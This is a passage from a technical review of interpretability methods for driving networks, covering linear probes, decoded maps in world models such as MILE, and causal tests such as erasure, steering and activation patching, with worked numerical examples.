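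Rescaled accuracy changes most sharply for the blinker. It stays close to zero throughout the vision encoder, then jumps from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. The language model cannot have created this information, since it has no direct access to the image. The probe failed in the vision encoder because its input was an average over all patches, which removes the distinction between left and right. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes in the vision encoder reached about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for another model, Qwen3-VL, at 5 metres.

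Every concept becomes harder to read with distance. The presence of a pedestrian is less readable at 30 to 50 metres, and the blinker is largely unreadable in the vision encoder from 20 metres onwards, a distance that a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers in about a second and a half. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the vision encoder, but some of it may come from their averaging over all image patches. A pedestrian 30 metres away occupies 49 by 92 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, so the few patches that show the pedestrian barely affect the average. In Ovis2.5, the rescaled accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rises by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, so at least some of the information had survived the vision encoder in a form the probe could not read there.

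### Unreadable, or readable and still wrong

According to Theodoridis and colleagues, a model can answer a question wrongly in two ways. In a *perceptual failure*, a linear probe cannot read the concept at the model's last layer. The pedestrian's walking direction is the clearest case. Probes were right 61–67% of the time, and the answers were no better than guessing. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe reads the concept well but the model still answers wrongly. InternVL3.5 identified the lit blinker 50% of the time, the same as guessing, while a probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time. DriveFusionQA also answered correctly only 50% of the time even though it was fine-tuned for driving, while its probe reached 89%.

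One possible cause of cognitive failure is the way these models choose words. A model may split its probability among several spellings of the right answer, such as "Two" and "tw", so that a wrong answer scores highest. A small classifier that combined the scores of a few such words closed much of the gap in some cases but did not help at all in others, so cognitive failure must have other causes too.

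The researchers also tested whether the probes generalised. Probes trained on simulated pedestrians at 5 metres correctly identified whether pedestrians were present in 82–98% of 168 real nuScenes images. In another test, the researchers added a probe's direction to the features while a model described an image, and checked whether the description changed to match. For instance, adding the "no person" direction should remove the pedestrian from the description. This worked in 94–100% of the usable cases for the presence of pedestrians and barrels. The criterion was generous, since one success among five steering strengths was enough, and the researchers did not compare the results with those from random directions.

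DriveFusionQA was the exception. Steering its features from "one pedestrian" towards "two" changed only 3 of 38 descriptions, although a probe could read the count with 82% accuracy. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the count's influence on the output, but they did not tune the steering enough to be sure.

How much of this applies to a network that steers? The rates of failure probably don't, for several reasons:

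- A vision-language model receives a question that directs it to the blinker or the pedestrian. Most driving policies get no such question, so a concept that becomes readable only in the language model's middle layers might never do so in a policy.
- The last step of a vision-language model is linear, so Theodoridis and colleagues can argue that information a linear probe cannot find there has no influence on the answer. The argument does not hold for a planner with further non-linear layers.
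- A planner that outputs waypoints does not have to choose between "Two" and "tw".

The result that does carry over is that near-perfect readability at a network's last layer is compatible with an output no better than chance.

### Networks that also drive

Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language model with an attached network (the action expert) that computes the car's trajectory, is closer to a driving policy. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) probed it for the speeds of the driven car and a marked vehicle nearby, each classed as stopped, slow or moderate. The scores are F1 averaged over the three classes, for which guessing gives 0.33. For the marked vehicle, a probe on the last layer scored 0.61 while the model's own answers scored 0.30. For the driven car, the scores were 0.74 and 0.44.

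The gap between the probe's results and the model's spoken answers therefore persists in a model built for driving, but Winter and colleagues did not probe the action expert. They note that it has access to everything in the vision-language part, which makes both the probe and the spoken answers indirect evidence about what controls the car. Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained on data derived from nuScenes, the dataset used for the test.

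The same study probed six vision-language models that lack Alpamayo's specialised driving training. With five frames of video, probes for the driven car's speed scored 0.74–0.82, while those for the marked vehicle's speed scored 0.29–0.50, in some cases no better than guessing. The marked vehicle's speed was harder to read after a question about that vehicle (a median of 0.39) than after one about the driven car (0.53). Cars in the same traffic often move at similar speeds, so a probe for another vehicle's speed may partly be reading the driven car's.

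Even the good scores for the driven car may not come from measuring motion. With Qwen3-VL, one of the models, shuffling the earlier frames lowered the probe's score only from 0.77 to 0.765. The probe may be relying on the type of road, or on how much the frames differ regardless of order.

In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026) probed the features used by the planner in ORION, a six-camera driving network. ORION's 32-layer language model compresses the whole plan into one vector, which the planner turns into waypoints. They probed this vector at every layer for the navigation command, which has six possible values and which the language model never receives as input. Probe accuracy was at chance (16.7%) before the first layer and 97.7% after it.

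That score may be too high. The random split put frames from the same route in both the training and test sets, and it should be hard to tell which way the route goes from a camera image taken well before a junction.

Babu and colleagues also passed each layer's vector to ORION's own planner, without retraining it. The average error of the resulting trajectories fell only gradually, from 6.23 metres before the first layer to 2.11 metres after the last. Decoders trained for the first layer recovered much of this difference, so much of the planning information was already present there, but in a form the planner was not trained to use. A successful probe at an early layer therefore doesn't show that the planner could use the information at that point, since later layers may still have to convert it.

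However, the navigation command is not part of the scene. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted labelled probes for traffic-light state, pedestrians or depth to the frozen features of a camera-based driving policy. Jeon and colleagues probe driving policies for surrounding vehicles, but those policies do not take images as input.

Other recent work approaches the question without labelled probes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) edits pedestrians out of the camera image and measures how far the plan moves. In every policy tested, removing pedestrians moved the plan less than half as far as making the scene look like night. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) find sparse features that respond to edits to a traffic light or stop sign in the image.

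In the closest result on depth, *Orbis 2* (2026) uses linear probes to read depth and semantic classes from the frozen features of a world model that does not choose the car's actions. MILE does drive, and its decoded maps include traffic lights, but an auxiliary decoder produces those maps rather than a probe fitted after training.

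## How do world-model drivers such as MILE decode scenes and futures?

A world-model driver predicts how its latent state will change and chooses its actions from that state. Developers often attach a decoder that turns the state into a top-down map of the scene. The same decoder can turn a predicted state into a map of a possible future. MILE is the standard example, but its maps do not necessarily show what the policy responds to.

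### An earlier driver with a decoded map

This design appeared two years before MILE in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020), which trained a car by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image and a lidar image, each 64 by 64 pixels, with the desired route drawn into the lidar image. It compressed these into a latent state of 288 numbers, which the policy used to choose the controls. A decoder turned the same state into a "mask", a small top-down picture showing the road, the route, nearby road users as green boxes and the driven car as a red box. The mask has no class for traffic lights, and the reward includes no penalty for running red lights.

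Over 10,000 simulated frames, the decoded masks differed from the true ones by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average can be this low even when the decoder misses small objects, because they cover so few pixels. For example, if the decoder leaves out a vehicle that covers 40 of the 4,096 pixels, and each of those pixels is completely wrong in one of three colour channels, the error for that frame rises by only 0.003.

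Chen, Li and Tomizuka also trained a version without mask labels, which learned to reconstruct only its sensor images. It too drove far better than four standard reinforcement-learning methods, which hardly learned to drive, so the good driving did not depend on the mask. They concede that the mask gives no intuition about how the system makes decisions.

MILE keeps the design in which a policy and a decoder share a state, but it learns from an expert's recorded driving instead of by trial and error. It also uses much larger camera images and no lidar, and adds traffic lights to the map. Hu's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, describes two networks that led up to MILE. The first predicted depth, semantic classes and motion in video, and the second predicted the future paths of other road users in a bird's-eye view.

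### From a camera image to a latent state

Hu, Corrado and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, trained MILE on 32 hours of CARLA driving by an expert with access to the simulator's true map. (Anthony Hu, the first author, is not the Hu of UniAD.) MILE receives one front-camera image, a small picture of the route and the car's speed. It processes them in four steps, five times a second:

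1. An image network computes 64 features at each of 4,160 positions in the picture.
2. For each position, the network estimates a probability for each of 37 possible distances, and places the features along the camera's line of sight accordingly. If one distance gets 70% and the next gets 30%, the features go to both places with those weights. This "lifts" the image into three dimensions.
3. The network adds up all the features that fall above the same patch of ground, which gives a bird's-eye-view grid of 48 by 48 cells.
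4. Another network compresses the grid, together with codes for the route and the speed, into one vector *x* of 512 numbers.

The grid holds 147,456 numbers, so the last step, which compresses it into a vector, discards most of the detail. Hu and colleagues compress it this much because the world model has to predict its own state, which is harder when the state is large. When they used grids as latent states instead, the car drove worse.

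MILE's latent state has two parts. The history *h* is deterministic and has 1,024 numbers, which a recurrent network computes from the previous state. The other part, *s*, is stochastic and has 512 numbers. A network outputs a mean and a spread for each of them, and MILE draws a random value from that distribution.

Two networks can supply the distribution of *s*:

posterior: *s*ₜ given *h*ₜ, the previous action and the new observation *x*ₜ

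prior: *s*ₜ given *h*ₜ and the policy's own estimate of the previous action

The posterior includes what the camera has just recorded. The prior is a forecast made without it. In normal driving, MILE uses the posterior.

The policy and the map decoder then each take the same 1,536 numbers as input. The policy has 5.9 million weights and outputs two values, acceleration and steering. The decoder has 34.2 million weights and assigns one of eight classes to each of 36,864 cells, which cover a square 38.4 metres wide. The classes are background, road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, and red, yellow or green light. The policy never receives the decoded map, so removing the decoder after training would not change how the car drives.

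### What the training puts into the state

With the weights that Hu and colleagues used, the training loss is roughly

*L* = *L*(action) + 0.1 *L*(map) + 0.001 *L*(forecast) + *L*(objects)

The action term is the difference between MILE's controls and the expert's. The map term penalises a wrong class in the decoded map, and the object terms help the decoder to separate individual vehicles and pedestrians. The forecast term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how much information the new image supplied that the forecast lacked. For a single number with the same spread *σ* in both distributions, it is

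(mean of posterior − mean of prior)² / 2*σ*²

A forecast that is off by two standard deviations has a penalty of 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. One cannot tell from the weights alone which term affects the state most, because the terms are on different scales.

The derivation also includes a term for reconstructing the camera image, but its weight was zero in practice. Training therefore requires the state to keep details such as a building's colour or a car's make only if they help with the map, the action or the forecast.

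During training, MILE also draws *s* from the prior instead of the posterior a quarter of the time, at random. Sometimes this happens for several steps in a row, which trains the network to cope with longer gaps between images.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, groups MILE with methods that use a learned world model to train a driving policy. In the survey's general formula for these methods, the policy collects rewards in predicted futures, but MILE has no reward function and its policy learns only by copying an expert.

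### Imagined futures

MILE can predict a future without receiving new images, which Hu and colleagues call driving in imagination. At each step, the policy computes an action from the current *h* and *s*, the recurrent network computes the next *h*, and MILE draws the next *s* from the prior. Forty steps cover eight seconds, and the decoder can turn the state at any step into a map. The draw of *s* is the only random part, and it makes repeated runs from the same starting point produce different futures.

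In an example from Hu and colleagues, the car approaches a green light. In one predicted future, the light stays green and the car drives through. In another, the light turns yellow and then red, and the car stops. By the end of the eight seconds, the left lane's light has turned green. Hu and colleagues write that the car stops because the model predicts that its light will turn red.

The maps are consistent with that explanation but also with others. The policy and the decoder take the same state as input, so one random draw can change both the action and the decoded light without the policy relying on the part of the state that the decoder displays as red. The action could also affect the decoded light. The expert mostly brakes at junctions when the light is red, and the prior takes the policy's action as an input, so braking could make a red light more likely in the next predicted state.

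An engineer could check this by forcing the car to brake in imagined futures while the light is green. Real lights don't turn red because a car brakes. If the imagined lights turn red more often when the car brakes than when it keeps going, part of the apparent reaction to the light is actually the effect of braking on the imagined light.

### What the driving tests measure

Hu and colleagues tested MILE in closed loop on ten routes in Town05, a simulated town absent from the training data, in four new kinds of weather. MILE's driving score was 61.1, against 46.5 for the best earlier method they tested. This score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each infraction. Their other main measure, cumulative reward, is the sum of points earned at each time step, with a maximum of one point per step for driving at a suitable speed near the centre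 of the lane and deductions for infractions.

| Version | Driving score | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|---|
| MILE, state rebuilt from the last 12 observations | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 7,621 ± 460 |
| The same, trained without map supervision | 55.0 ± 3.3 | 7,183 ± 107 |
| The same, trained without the forecast term | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 6,084 ± 1,429 |
| A version that uses only a single image | 59.6 ± 3.6 | 6,630 ± 168 |
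| MILE, state updated continuously and never reset | 62.1 ± 0.5 | 7,532 ± 1,122 |
| The same, with noise added to the past state | 48.8 ± 1.8 | 3,603 ± 780 |
| Expert | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 8,694 ± 88 |

Map supervision probably helps a little. Without it, the driving score falls by 6.1 points and the reward by 6%, but the error ranges overlap in both cases, and each figure is an average of only three runs. The driving score is also an unreliable way to rank these versions, since removing the forecast term raised the score but lowered the reward.

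The version without map supervision may be more interesting to probe. It drives almost as well, yet no map loss shaped its state. If a probe could read traffic lights or lanes from that state, the model would have picked up the information by learning to drive and predict. Hu and colleagues do not report such a result.

Adding noise to MILE's past state cut the reward by more than half, so its driving does depend on that state. This rules out one explanation of why MILE can run without resets, namely that it ignores the past and relies on the newest image.

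The test can't identify which content matters, because the noise disturbs everything in the state at once, including lanes, lights, other cars, speed, and anything the decoder doesn't display. The size of the drop also doesn't measure how valuable the past is. The single-image version has no past state and still gets 6,630, far more than the 3,603 MILE gets with a corrupted one. Much of the drop must therefore come from feeding the network false information rather than from removing useful information about the past.

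In another test, MILE alternated between observing images and imagining what came next without them, within windows of two seconds. It could spend up to 30% of the time imagining without a significant drop in driving score, and its decoded maps stayed fairly accurate. The predicted states therefore seem to contain enough information for the policy to act on. However, 30% of two seconds is only 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels five metres. Much of what matters on the road hardly changes in that time, so this result is weaker evidence of an ability to predict than the eight-second futures might suggest. A useful comparison would be a car that repeats its last action whenever the images stop.

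### Does MILE respond to the light?

The best evidence that MILE uses traffic lights to drive comes from an experiment on image size. Hu and colleagues trained versions of MILE on smaller images, in which a red light is almost impossible to make out. With images of 75 by 120 pixels, the car ran 3.07 red lights per kilometre. At the full 600 by 960 pixels it ran 0.13, about 24 times fewer, and the expert ran 0.04. Collisions with vehicles fell only about threefold, from 0.77 to 0.24 per kilometre. The larger drop for red lights suggests that MILE's driving depends on seeing the light itself, and not only the cars stopped in front of it.

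This is a better result than in Xiao and colleagues' study, where probes could read the light but the behaviour-cloned car crossed on red most of the time. It still doesn't show a link between MILE's actions and its decoded map, because the versions are separately trained networks and the policy may read the light's colour from different numbers in the state than the decoder does.

Editing the traffic light in the latent state would directly test whether the policy uses the information that the decoder reads. An engineer could collect states from pairs of scenes that differ only in the color of the light, average the differences (red-light state minus green-light state), and add the result to the state as the car approaches a green light. If the decoded map then shows a red light but the car drives on, the policy is not using that information. No published study appears to have done this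 with MILE.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* takes the most similar approach, but it removes pedestrians from the camera image instead of editing features. It checks the removals with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. Because editing the image changes every feature that depends on it, the method can show that a pedestrian affects the plan but not which features are responsible.

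### A clear map may come from the training or the decoder

MILE's training penalised the model whenever its auxiliary decoder failed to decode red lights from the latent state, so their presence there is expected. The decoded maps show that the training worked, including in a new town.

A better target for a probe would be something absent from the map labels, such as a stop sign. Hu and colleagues describe MILE pausing at one, and stop signs are not among the eight classes. If a linear probe could detect an approaching stop sign from the frozen state, and did better than a probe given only the car's speed, the map loss could not be the direct reason the state encodes the sign.

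In *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), a feature network trained to produce bird's-eye-view maps from real nuScenes recordings did poorly when moved to CARLA. Its decoded maps were much clearer after reinforcement learning in CARLA, though the evidence is only a few sample frames. Learning to drive may improve a network's description of the scene, or the features may just have adapted to the look of the simulator.

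A separate problem is that a strong decoder can draw details that the latent state does not contain. MILE's decoder starts every scene from the same learned block of 3 by 3 positions, with 512 numbers at each, and enlarges it in stages to 192 by 192 cells. At each stage, the latent state rescales and shifts whole channels, a technique known as adaptive instance normalisation. The state therefore selects and mixes spatial patterns that the decoder has already learned, instead of specifying the map cell by cell. From a state that indicates little more than "crossroads, slightly to the left", such a decoder could draw four complete roads with plausible kerbs and lane markings.

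A first test is to give the decoder the state from a random frame and score its map against the true scene. If it still gets 70% of the road cells right, compared with 90% for the correct state, only the 20-point difference depends on information about this scene. Each class should be scored separately, because roads fill much of the map and a traffic light fills very little.

That test would not catch a decoder that fills in the details of a typical crossroads. To catch one, an engineer could build pairs of scenes that differ in one unusual detail, such as a junction with and without its right-hand road. If the decoder draws the missing road anyway, either the state lacks the detail or the decoder does not use it. A small probe trained on the frozen state to detect whether the road is missing can help distinguish these cases. If the probe succeeds, the state contained the information and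 the decoder did not use it.

The difference matters when people use decoded maps to explain crashes. Chen, Li and Tomizuka describe a collision with a vehicle that was partly in the driven car's lane. The decoded mask places that vehicle entirely in its own lane, so they infer that the agent misjudged the vehicle's position. They also note that almost all vehicles in the training data kept to their lanes. A decoder trained on such data might draw the vehicle in the usual place even if the latent state encoded its true position, in which case the policy failed for some other reason.

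A comparison between networks can depend heavily on the probe or decoder used to read their features. *Orbis 2*, a driving world model that generates video but does not drive, provides an example. With linear probes for depth, its features gave an error of 4.16 metres, clearly worse than the 3.89 metres for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. With a much stronger decoder, trained from scratch on each network's frozen features, the errors were 3.02 metres for Orbis 2 and 3.04 metres for DINOv2. The two tests split the data differently, so the drop in error is not meaningful in itself. But the gap between the networks almost disappeared, and the second result alone would suggest that their features were equally good for depth.

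### Driving world models trained without maps

Many recent driving world models train without labelled maps. *World4Drive* (2025) learns by comparing its predictions with what the cameras later record, and uses predicted futures to choose among candidate trajectories. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) still uses map supervision. It predicts how the scene will look from above if the car follows a given trajectory, and trains this prediction by decoding it into a semantic map.

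A world model trained without a map loss is in principle a better subject for a decoder, because a map loss can't explain what the decoder recovers. But many of these models start from a large image network trained on other images, and that training already makes roads and cars easy to decode.

The model in *Orbis 2* first learned to compress images into a form that matches DINOv2's features, then learned to predict the future in that form. Linear probes for semantic classes on street scenes scored 57.2 on the compressed images and 58.3 on the finished predictor, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true areas, out of 100. Learning to predict traffic therefore added about one point. With the more common training method, in which the model always predicts the next frame from clean earlier frames, the predictor scored 55.0.

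The same study found that the realism of a model's video is a poor indicator of what its features contain. It compared two small versions, one predicting in a detailed latent space and the other in a more abstract one. Over 16 seconds, the detailed version's video was much closer to real video (a distance of 170 against 490 on the usual measure), but its features scored only 32.7 for semantic classes, against 47.9 for the abstract version.

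Developers of map-free drivers disagree about what predicted futures are for. *Latent-WAM* (2026) removes its world model after training and concludes that the benefit comes from better features, not from explicit prediction. A future decoded for such a driver would show something that the policy never receives. *DriveFuture* (2026) instead feeds predicted future states to the planner while the car drives.

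In *ForeDrive*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) do the same and test whether it affects planning. Their network predicts camera image features one, two, three and four seconds ahead, and the planner combines these with the features of the current image. They measure planning on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan out of 100 while the other road users follow their recorded paths.

A decoder trained on ForeDrive's frozen encoder can reconstruct the coarse structure of the camera image. The encoder was initialized from DINOv3, so its information about that structure may come from DINOv3's pretraining rather than from learning to drive.

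The planning tests are more informative. A simplified version of the network scored 89.4 with predicted futures and 88.9 when its planner was trained without them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the futures with zeros at test time, the score dropped to 88.0. The planner therefore uses the predicted states, but they add about half a point. The rest of the drop probably comes from giving the planner an input it was never trained on, as the noise did with MILE.

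More accurate predictions did not lead to better plans. When the planning loss could not change the encoder, the predicted features were closer to the actual future features (a similarity of 0.84, against 0.76 for the full method), but the planning score was lower (at most 88.6, against 89.9). The similarities are not strictly comparable, because each version's predictions are compared with features from its own encoder.

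Wang and colleagues also shuffled the four predicted states, so that the planner received, for example, the four-second prediction in place of the one-second prediction. The score stayed at 89.4, so it didn't depend on the order of the states, even though a decoder could turn them into a sequence of pictures, one for each second.

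## How can one test whether the policy uses what is decoded?

A reading can pass every control for artefacts and still have no bearing on how the car drives. The step from one to the other usually rests on a short argument:

1. A probe or decoder recovers X from the features, where X might be the state of a traffic light.
2. The policy takes the same features as input.
3. Therefore the policy acts on X.

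Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. A planner may receive 512 numbers, but its output may not depend on the combination of them that the probe reads. The argument also needs the premise that the policy uses whatever is easy to read in its input. This premise may seem plausible because training shaped the features, and the network seems unlikely to encode the light if it has no use for it.

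Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can decode a property that a network did not need for its task. They trained language networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using either a training set entirely in the past tense, where tense could not help, or a set of the same size with mixed tenses. They then probed the networks for tense on sentences where it varied. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training, against 50% for guessing.

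Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were learned earlier from other text. With random initial vectors, the scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. A driving network that starts from a pretrained image network may likewise encode pedestrians for reasons unrelated to driving.

In a simpler test, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Shrinking the network's features made the "c" harder to detect without hurting performance on the task. Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of the reason the network kept this information, and UniAD's bird's-eye-view grid has plenty of spare capacity.

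### An example with two numbers

A probe can decode information that the policy does not use. For example, suppose a driving network has only two features. *Light* is +1 for red and −1 for green, and *speed* is +1 when the car is moving at 10 metres per second and −1 when it is standing still. The planner multiplies *light* by 0 and *speed* by 1, so it always plans to continue at the present speed. A probe that reads *light* identifies the colour every time, but changing that feature from green to red does not change the plan.

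In recordings, light and speed are correlated. Suppose the frames are the 1,000 from the junction example, in which the car stands still in 450 of the 500 red frames and moves in 450 of the 500 green ones. One simple way to build a linear probe is to take the average red frame minus the average green frame as its direction. The averages are (1, −0.8) and (−1, 0.8), so the direction is (2, −1.6) and the probe's score is

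2 × *light* − 1.6 × *speed*

A positive score means red. This probe is right on all 1,000 frames, including the 100 where speed suggests the wrong colour, so it passes the strictest accuracy check. But its direction still has a speed component. If an engineer adds (2, −1.6) to the features of a car approaching a green light at 10 metres per second, the features change from (−1, 1) to (1, −0.6). The probe now outputs red, and the planned speed falls to 2 metres per second. The car appears to brake for a red light, although its planner does not use traffic lights at all.

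Taking differences only between frames with the same speed fixes this. It gives the direction (2, 0), and adding that direction leaves the plan unchanged. In this example, logistic regression with no penalty on large weights would eventually find the same direction, but real features seldom include one number that exactly encodes the light.

### Erasing the information

If a policy uses the light, removing the light from its features should change what it does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested language models this way with a procedure called iterative null-space projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear probe. For a probe with a single direction *w* of length 1, it then computes

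*h′* = *h* − (*w*·*h*) *w*

which leaves that probe nothing to read. A new probe trained on the result may find another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe beats the majority class by more than a point. The later layers of the network then run, unchanged, on the erased features.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

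| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word prediction, before → after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% → 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% → 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% → 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% → 7.1% | 12.3% |

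A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase from BERT's vectors, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the vectors. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of erasing, although six is a small sample.

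Erasing a property can also remove information that is only correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the layers after the edit. For parts of speech, word prediction recovered to 97.3%, so losing that property was enough to explain the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

A null result at one layer also doesn't show that the whole network ignores the information. The researchers suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end did lower its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions.

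*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with one formula:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − mean of *h*)

*W* rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The paper proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average feature vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a label with two classes. INLP removed 36 directions for another two-class label, the start of a phrase.

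Requiring equal averages is a problem when the light correlates with speed. In the two-number example, cars at red lights are slower on average, so a linear probe can predict the light from *speed* alone. To erase the light completely, LEACE has to change *speed* as well. The table shows what each edit does to a car approaching a green light at 10 metres per second.

| Edit | *Light*, *speed* afterwards | Planned speed (m/s) |
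|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 1 | 10 |
| Set *light* to red | 1, 1 | 10 |
| Add the red-minus-green difference from all 1,000 frames | 1, −0.6 | 2 |
| LEACE, fitted to all 1,000 frames | 0, 0.2 | 6 |
| LEACE, fitted to equal numbers of frames from all four combinations of light and speed | 0, 1 | 10 |

The fourth row is a false alarm because the planner gives the light no weight. Any complete linear eraser fitted to those frames would produce the same false alarm, including SPLINCE, which preserves the features' covariance with a chosen task label. Fitting the eraser to balanced frames avoids the problem here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses the related approach of imposing the erasure condition separately within each stratum of the task. In driving, the strata could be narrow bands of speed and braking.

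LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear probes and other linear readouts. Suppose a feature is 0 at every green light and either +1 or −1, equally often, at red ones. Its average is 0 for both colours, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a planner that squares the feature can stop at every red light. After a null result, the engineer should train a stronger, nonlinear probe on the erased features. If that probe can still recover the light's colour, the policy might still be using it.

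### Adding a direction

Erasing the light leaves the planner with features that indicate neither colour, and it is hard to say how a good driver should respond to that. An edit that makes a green light read as red has an obvious expected effect, which is braking:

*h′* = *h* + *αw*

The number *α* sets the strength of the edit. A sensible starting value is the typical distance along *w* between matched red and green frames. If the policy uses the light, its planned speed should fall as *α* rises, and the reverse edit should make it plan to start when the car is waiting at a red light.

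Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, carried out a careful version on networks that choose the order in which to visit a set of points. They first trained linear probes to predict which points a solver called LEHD would visit several steps later. They then worked out the route LEHD would take if it had to start with its second choice, and strengthened the "future" reading of the points two to five steps along that route:

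*r′* = *r* + *αw* / ‖*w*‖²

Dividing by the squared length of *w* makes the probe's score rise by exactly *α*. The edit left both candidates for the next step unchanged, so any change in LEHD's preference between them had to come through the later points. The researchers measured this change as the change in the gap between the two candidates' scores. They compared it with the effects of edits of the same size in random directions and of edits at other, randomly chosen future steps, and concluded that LEHD's representations of future points influence its next choice.

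A driving version of this test would edit the network's activations to strengthen the decoded prediction "in three seconds, this vehicle will cut in" and measure the change in planned speed over the next second.

### Patching in features from another run

The edited features need not come from a formula. In activation patching, the engineer runs the network on a scene with a red light and stores its features, then runs it on the same scene with a green light and swaps some of the stored features in. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the version for a single direction *v* of length 1:

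*h′*(green) = *h*(green) + (*p*(red) − *p*(green)) *v*

where *p* = *v*·*h* is how far the features lie along *v* in each run.

The engineer learns more from patching a small part of the network, such as the bird's-eye-view cells around the junction, one object query, or a single direction. Replacing everything the planner receives is bound to produce the red-light plan, which only confirms that the two images lead to different plans. The two scenes must match in everything but the light, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard to find in recordings.

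### How these tests go wrong

Makelov and colleagues describe how patching can produce false positives. In the two-number network, the features of a car moving at 10 metres per second are (1, 1) when the light is red and (−1, 1) when it is green. Patching the red scene's component along *v* = (1, −1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two numbers, into the green scene changes the features to (0, 0) and lowers the planned speed from 10 to 5 metres per second. This happens even though the planner ignores the light and the car's speed is the same in both scenes.

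The patch works because *v* combines two unrelated directions. *Light* differs between the scenes but doesn't affect the plan, while *speed* affects the plan but doesn't differ between the scenes. Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. The patch measures the difference in *light* and writes half of it into *speed*. They found real cases in language models, among directions that a search had selected for their effect on the output. Such a search can easily favour this kind of mixture.

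Replacing both numbers exposes the illusion, because the features become (1, 1) and the plan stays at 10 metres per second. A direction is suspect if patching it changes the plan but patching the whole component does not. The engineer can also split *v* into its parts and patch each alone. In this example, neither patch changes the plan.

False negatives arise when the network holds the same information twice. Suppose two features record the light and the planner brakes if either shows red. When both show red, changing one to green has no effect, although the planner uses both. When both show green, changing one to red makes the planner brake, so edits are worth running in both directions. Makelov and colleagues also cite work by McGrath and others on language models in which normally inactive components take over when an edit disables another component.

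*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a driving network called DriveInsight in CARLA by setting its planner's inputs to zero one at a time. Zeroing the bird's-eye-view features made the driving much worse. Zeroing the list of obstacles, the stop signs, the map or the navigation command made no significant difference, and the paper concludes that these inputs are insignificant for planning. But DriveInsight computes its bird's-eye-view features from cameras and lidar, which also detect the obstacles, so the planner may depend heavily on information about obstacles and get it from those features.

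As a control, one can edit the information on every route by which it can reach the planner. This is simple in principle in MILE, because the latent state is the policy's only input. For networks with many layers, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property one layer at a time so that later layers cannot recover it from any trace left in earlier ones. A new probe trained at the planner's input can confirm that the property can no longer be decoded there.

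Edits can also push the features outside their normal range, and the plan may then change because the planner was not trained on such inputs. In the two-number example, LEACE fitted to all 1,000 frames gives a car waiting at a green light a planned speed of −4 metres per second. The noise added to MILE's past state has the same weakness. DriveInsight is less vulnerable than most because its developers randomly replaced inputs with zeros during training.

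The usual control for this is a set of random directions of the same size, but it is a weak control because a planner may be insensitive to most of them. A stricter control is the direction for something that is just as easy to decode but irrelevant to driving, such as the colour-changing shop sign suggested earlier as a control for probes. It also helps to keep *α* within the range seen in real frames, and to check that the readings for speed, lanes and other cars stay the same while the light changes.

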